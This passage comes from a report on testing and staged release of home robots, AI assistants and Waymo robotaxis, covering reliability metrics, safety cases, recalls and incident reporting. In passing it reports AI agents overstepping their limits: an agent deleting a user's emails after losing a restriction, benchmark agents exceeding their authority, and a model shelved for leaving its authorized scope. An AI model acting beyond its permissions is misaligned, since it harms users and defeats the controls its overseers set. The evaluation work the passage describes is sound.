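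The intervals also assume that trials are independent, but trials in the same home are not. For example, the robot may fail every time in a kitchen with dark worktops. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r to get the equivalent number of independent trials, where m is the number of trials per home and r measures how alike results in one home are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, a hundred trials in five homes are equivalent to only about 15 independent trials, while a hundred trials in 50 homes are equivalent to about 77. With a fixed budget, a tester therefore learns more about unfamiliar homes by running a few trials in each of many homes.

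Home robots have to be tested in homes that are new to them. If engineers study a failure in a test home and retrain the robot to avoid it, that home has become training data, and they need a different one to test the next version. Someone other than the maker should choose the homes, since a company will naturally prefer easier ones, such as those with wide doorways and good light.

Blinded scoring keeps testers' hopes from affecting the results. A tester who knows that the robot is running the new software may give it a second chance to grip a cup, or call a table clear when one spoon remains. The company should write the scoring rules first, run the old and new versions in random order, and have the videos scored by someone who doesn't know which version each one shows. Figure used blind evaluations for Helix 2.5.

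Testers must also count human help. Suppose a remote operator took over briefly in 6 of the robot's 18 successes. Its unaided success rate is then 12 in 20, or 60%, with an interval of 36% to 81%. Both rates are useful to a buyer, because 18 in 20 describes the service with remote help and 12 in 20 describes the robot alone. Moving a chair out of the way or restarting a trial after the robot freezes also counts as help. If testers discard the trials they had to restart, they leave out failures that an owner would have to deal with.

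### Repeated attempts by assistants

Testers can run a software agent thousands of times at little cost, so they can measure whether it succeeds every time. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the agent has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is pᵏ. The overall score is the average of pass^k over all tasks.

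Consider three assistants that each complete 90% of bookings on average, and a user who makes the same kind of booking eight times a year:

| How success varies between tasks | Average success | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first assistant is more likely than not to make at least one mistake in a year. The third fails on only one kind of booking, which the user can learn to avoid.

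The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the first assistant, pass@8 is almost 100%. That measure suits a programmer who can try eight pieces of code and keep one that works, but it would overstate the reliability of an assistant that buys a ticket on its first attempt. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, cubing 0.8 gives a biased estimate of 51% for pass^3. Only four of the ten ways to choose three of those runs contain no failure, so the unbiased estimate is 40%.

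Rabanser and colleagues go beyond repeated success. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, ran each task five times, and calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (three) | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently |
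| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The second predictability measure is whether an assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which calibration alone doesn't show. An assistant that states 90% confidence in every booking and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which bookings to check.

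Accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score, which combines the first three groups. Models from the leading companies had similar scores, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer.

The study has several limits. It ran each task only five times, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will complete all five runs of a task 59% of the time and look perfectly consistent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 for consistency of outcome, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. Two benchmarks can't represent everything that people ask of an assistant. A language model judged the rule violations. The researchers tested accidental faults but not attacks. They also weighted the three groups equally, although someone who cares only about the final booking may not mind if the agent takes different steps each time.

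A more basic objection is that reliability will come by itself as models become more capable. The mathematics partly supports this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task scores 0.36 for consistency of outcome, one that succeeds on 90% scores 0.64, one that succeeds on 99% scores 0.96, and one that never fails is necessarily consistent. On this view, the models in the study were not yet accurate enough to remove most of the variation, and the problem will shrink as their accuracy approaches 100%.

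The objection is probably right about consistency on tasks that models have almost mastered, but it is less convincing for the other groups. An agent can become more accurate without getting better at recognising its remaining errors, and a higher success rate does not in itself make those errors less severe. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority about as often in tasks they completed as in tasks they did not. The combined predictability score also tends to rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at recognising its errors, which makes it more notable that the overall improvement was small. Newer models may break this pattern, but finding out requires measuring their reliability separately.

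### The safety case

None of these tests is enough alone. Crash counts arrive late and cover old software, while scenario tests include only the dangers that someone thought of or a simulator could generate. A safety case is a structured written argument that connects such evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo decides what level of safety is reasonable for each software release before its cars use it, with a safety case that describes the system, the test methods and the results. It says its comparisons with human drivers are not meant to establish that level.

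Breaking a claim into parts can make a rare failure testable. Suppose the maker of a home robot claims that it will injure a child in fewer than one in a million close approaches. Testing this directly would take three million approaches without an injury. The maker could argue in steps instead:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to detect a child in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 approaches by child-sized dummies without a miss, in homes that the maker didn't choose | Children hidden by furniture; a change of camera |
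| When it does miss one, its arm strikes hard enough to injure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 impacts on an instrumented dummy, all below a limit suitable for children | The robot is holding something hot or sharp |
| The two failures are independent | An analysis of causes that could produce both | A software fault that both blinds the robot and speeds up its arm |

The argument now needs six thousand trials instead of three million, but it depends on its third step. If one fault causes both failures in 1 approach in 10,000, the injury rate is about 100 times the claimed rate, and neither set of trials is likely to reveal it. Confidence also falls as steps are added. Each set of trials has up to a 5% chance of passing a robot that doesn't meet the limit being tested, so the chance that at least one of the two conclusions is wrong can approach 10%.

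UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, describes what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor should contain. It lists hazards, faults and situations that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. Instead, the developer must state what counts as acceptable and defend it. This lets the standard cover very different vehicles but leaves the hardest judgement to the developer and the assessor.

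Liu and colleagues list UL 4600 among the standards they consider inadequate for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. They argue that existing standards concentrate on components and predetermined scenarios, and that outsiders should test how the vehicle behaves in traffic. This criticism fits standards for crash protection or electronic faults better than it fits UL 4600, which covers the whole argument for safety. But a vehicle can drive poorly even when its safety argument is well organised, so an assessor would be wise to ask for behavioural tests like those Liu and colleagues propose as part of the evidence.

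The main risk with a safety case is that the people writing it want it to succeed. A developer can collect many favourable results without ever looking for a situation that would refute the case. The third column of the table partly remedies this by giving the assessor specific things to try. For example, an assessor could place a crouching, child-sized dummy behind a chair, or give the robot a hot pan to hold.

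Pan and colleagues extend the idea to AI systems in general with a written reliability case, which also lists the changes that require new evidence. For the home robot, a new camera would invalidate the first row of evidence, and the maker could not repeat its one-in-a-million claim until someone reran the 3,000 approaches. The impact measurements would remain valid as long as the arm and its control software stayed the same.

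## Releasing in stages, detecting failures and repairing them

However good a safety case is, the public will use the machine in situations that no tester tried. Developers release it in stages so that a fault affects few people before someone finds it. They start with supervised use in a narrow operating domain, widen the domain when the evidence supports it, and narrow it again if something goes wrong.

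### Widening use one step at a time

Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages. Its cars first used freeways only with a safety driver aboard, and in 2024 they began carrying employees without one in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In November 2025 the company opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Only some riders had access at first, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved a larger operating domain, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan.

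A personal assistant can start by only proposing actions, which the developer compares with what the user then does. It can then take actions the user can undo, and start spending money only in the last stage. A home robot can start by handling plastic cups while an operator watches. As in testing, the developer should count every intervention in these supervised stages as a failure.

Developers should decide when to move to the next stage by counting encounters with each hazard, because counting only trips can mislead. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once in 5,000 trips and drives into one in ten of the closed lanes it meets. A trial of 10,000 trips has an 82% chance of passing without the car entering a closed lane, but a service with 500,000 trips a week would have about ten entries a week. By the rule of three, showing that the car enters fewer than 1% of closures takes 300 closures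 without an entry, or about 1.5 million ordinary trips. The developer can reach 300 closures sooner by sending cars with safety drivers past known roadworks.

### What to record and when to pull back

A log must contain enough information for an engineer to reconstruct why the machine acted as it did. A car's log needs the sensor data, the software version, the predictions, the chosen path and any exchange with remote staff. For an assistant, the log should record each proposed action, the permissions in force at the time and the gateway's decision. The developer should keep this log in the gateway, outside the agent's control.

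Near misses deserve as much attention as accidents because there are more of them. Examples include a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, a glass slipping in a robot's grip, and a user cancelling an assistant's purchase in time. Each count should be divided by the number of chances for that failure, such as the number of stopped school buses the cars met, or a growing fleet will seem to be getting worse.

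A company should set its rule for pulling back before release, so that nobody has to invent one during a crisis. Suppose it accepts one entry into a closed lane per 10 million freeway miles, and its cars drive a million such miles a week. If entries are independent and happen at that rate, two in one week would occur only about once in four years, so after two the company should take the cars off freeways at once, even before it knows the cause. A single entry would occur about every ten weeks and could prompt a review the same day. The rule also has to state what evidence the company needs before the cars return.

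### The school-bus repair

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Most of these dates come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues software that changes how its cars predict other road users' behaviour |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds while the stop arm is still out |
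| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of a similar event in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 1 December | Austin's school district counts Waymo's 20th citation of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after wrong advice from a remote worker |
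| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems with school buses until the August release changed the prediction method. The software then wrongly identified some cars as blocking a stopped bus, and they moved on to clear its path. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case three days before the first related citation, and its engineers traced the cause in October after the rate of such events rose. The fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way.

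Early signs suggested that this was only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district alone counted 20. Atlanta's schools reported six cases going back to May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025), so at least some apparently came before the August release. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee compliance. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

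In December, Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Even if that is true, it may not be good enough. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the same stopped bus in the January incident. The Waymo moved because the remote worker gave it a wrong answer, an error that changing the car's priorities could not have prevented.

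NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This shows that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. NHTSA doesn't give a count, and the period after the fix may have been longer, with more cars on the road.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In autumn 2025, it received more than one a week in Austin alone. Even at one a week, ten school weeks without a citation would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 times, so something has probably improved, though not necessarily the software. Fewer trips near schools or less enforcement would also reduce citations, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The number of passes per thousand stopped buses would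 settle whether the software improved, but only Waymo has the data to calculate it.

### The closed freeway lanes

The first half of this timeline comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended in July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
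| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
| 29 July | The press reports that freeway rides are returning |
| From 1 October | Cars enter closed freeway lanes 11 times |
| 6 November | Waymo tightens its operating limits to keep cars away from closures |
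| 9 November | Three more cars drive into coned-off lanes, part of the 11 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of about 4,500 vehicles, without a final remedy |

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV dates an incident with three cars on US Highway 101 to 5 November. Infobae gives 9 November for three entries. If both dates are right, cars drove into closures both just before and just after the new limits.

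Waymo pulled back within a day of the events of 19 April and 18 May, but it was weaker at deciding when to return. The April measures improved how the cars dealt with freeway closures, but in May the cars entered by another route, through gaps in a line of cones. The June software addressed that too by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them priority over other freeway hazards and making a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. That last change was well judged, since a passenger in May told CBS News that his car had sped up past the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

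Thirteen entries led to the first recall and 11 to the second, but without knowing how many closures the cars encountered, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the rate fell. The June changes may also have made entries less dangerous without making them rarer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, though cars entering closures could still endanger the people working there.

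The November limits failed within three days. Limits meant to keep cars away from closures work only if the company knows where the closures are, but a ban on all freeway driving doesn't require that knowledge. Waymo had taken the same first step in the flooded-road recall.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, had objected to this pattern in June. He argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent review after the single event of 11 April. The autumn entries support his complaint about quick fixes. One event should also stop a whole service if it is severe enough, and a car moving at freeway speed among people on foot justifies at least a short stop.

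Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April let California's DMV restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations instead of suspending the whole service, so Waymo's cars could keep working on city streets. The ban has no end date. To lift it, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, which requires more than fixing how they handle cones. The order also cites the traffic-break incident of 6 November.

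In late November, Waymo was still developing the remedy and had returned to the first stage of release, testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

### Why repairs fail, and how to test one

Engineers often fix the reported examples of a failure without fixing the whole class. The April measures dealt with closed ramps, when they needed to cover every closed lane, however the crew had marked it. Similarly, the school-bus fix changed the car's reasoning, but a car could still pass a stopped bus for other reasons, such as bad advice.

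A change can also break something that used to work, as the August 2025 release did. The repair for that release could do the same. If a car now waits for a school bus no matter what else happens, it may block an ambulance, which is the kind of problem the original rule was meant to prevent.

Other repairs look good because engineers test them on the cases that prompted them. If they adjust the software until it handles all 13 recorded entries, its success on them is weak evidence that it will handle the next closure. Waymo told NHTSA that it had successfully validated the school-bus fix before installing it, but the filing doesn't describe the cases Waymo used. Ordinary carmakers have this trouble too. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query into a Ford software update after five owners reported that their rear-view cameras still froze.

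A developer could test the school-bus repair like this:

1. Reproduce the failure with the old software. If the old version passes, the test doesn't contain the fault.
2. Define the class by its outcome, which here is a car passing a bus that has its signals on, for any reason.
3. Have people who didn't write the fix prepare new cases and keep them from the engineers. A lorry might hide the stop arm, or a remote worker might give the wrong answer.
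4. Repeat the tests that the old version passed, and add cases where waiting is wrong, such as an ambulance behind the car.
5. Release the fix to part of the fleet, and compare failures per encounter with the rest.

The last step takes time. If the old software wrongly passed two of every 1,000 stopped buses, the developer needs about 1,500 such encounters without a failure to show any improvement, and about 15,000 to show a tenfold one. Until then, cars with the fix should keep any limits that applied before it, such as staying away from schools at drop-off time.

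The same steps apply to an assistant. After Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, it saved a rule about getting approval. If she was right about the cause, the class of failure is the loss of any restriction during a long job. The tests should therefore include other restrictions and other jobs, each long enough that the agent summarises its context several times.

### Two releases held back

A developer that finds a problem before release can leave the old version in use, which is usually far cheaper than a recall. In June 2024 Apple announced new Siri features that would draw on a user's messages and emails and take actions inside apps. It postponed them in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that month that an Apple manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

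Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later told the Wall Street Journal that early versions had worked, but not reliably enough when people made requests that weren't expected. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a more personal Siri, due that year.

Holding the features back was reasonable. An assistant that fails one time in five can still be useful for finding a photo, but not for sending messages without a check. Apple's mistake was advertising the features to people buying new phones before making them reliable.

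The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Siri's reported failures were mostly failures to do what users asked, while an agent that exceeds its scope does things they didn't ask for. A higher success rate can make up for the first kind of failure but not the second, so OpenAI was right to treat scope as a condition for release. Outsiders can't judge how strict the condition was, because the reports don't give the failure rate or the limit the company applied.

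### Who has to report an incident

Vehicles have the most developed reporting rules of the three. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

Companies must also notify the regulator of a safety defect even if they have already repaired it. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes how Waymo updated every car after collisions with chains and gates, then filed a recall months later. Companies then file progress reports on the recall, with eight quarterly and three annual reports for the June closed-lane recall, according to NHTSA (2026).

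The order covers only crashes, so it misses a car that passes a school bus or drives between cones without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It then had to infer from the fleet's two million miles a week that there had probably been earlier cases. If companies had been required to report a few kinds of near misses, along with the number of encounters, NHTSA would have had better evidence sooner.

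Home robots come under general product law. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of it. That would cover a robot that tends to fall on people. But no rule like NHTSA's order requires the manufacturer to report each fall, or how often remote operators have to step in.

Reporting for assistants is even patchier. European data-protection law requires companies to report many leaks of personal data within 72 hours. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A deleted inbox or an unwanted swimsuit would not normally qualify. The public knows about such cases mainly because users posted about them or spoke to reporters.

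A useful report could be short and leave out private content. It would give the action, the permission in force, the software version, whether the user could undo the result, and how many similar actions the assistant took that month. Without the last figure, a popular assistant would look more dangerous than one that hardly anyone uses.
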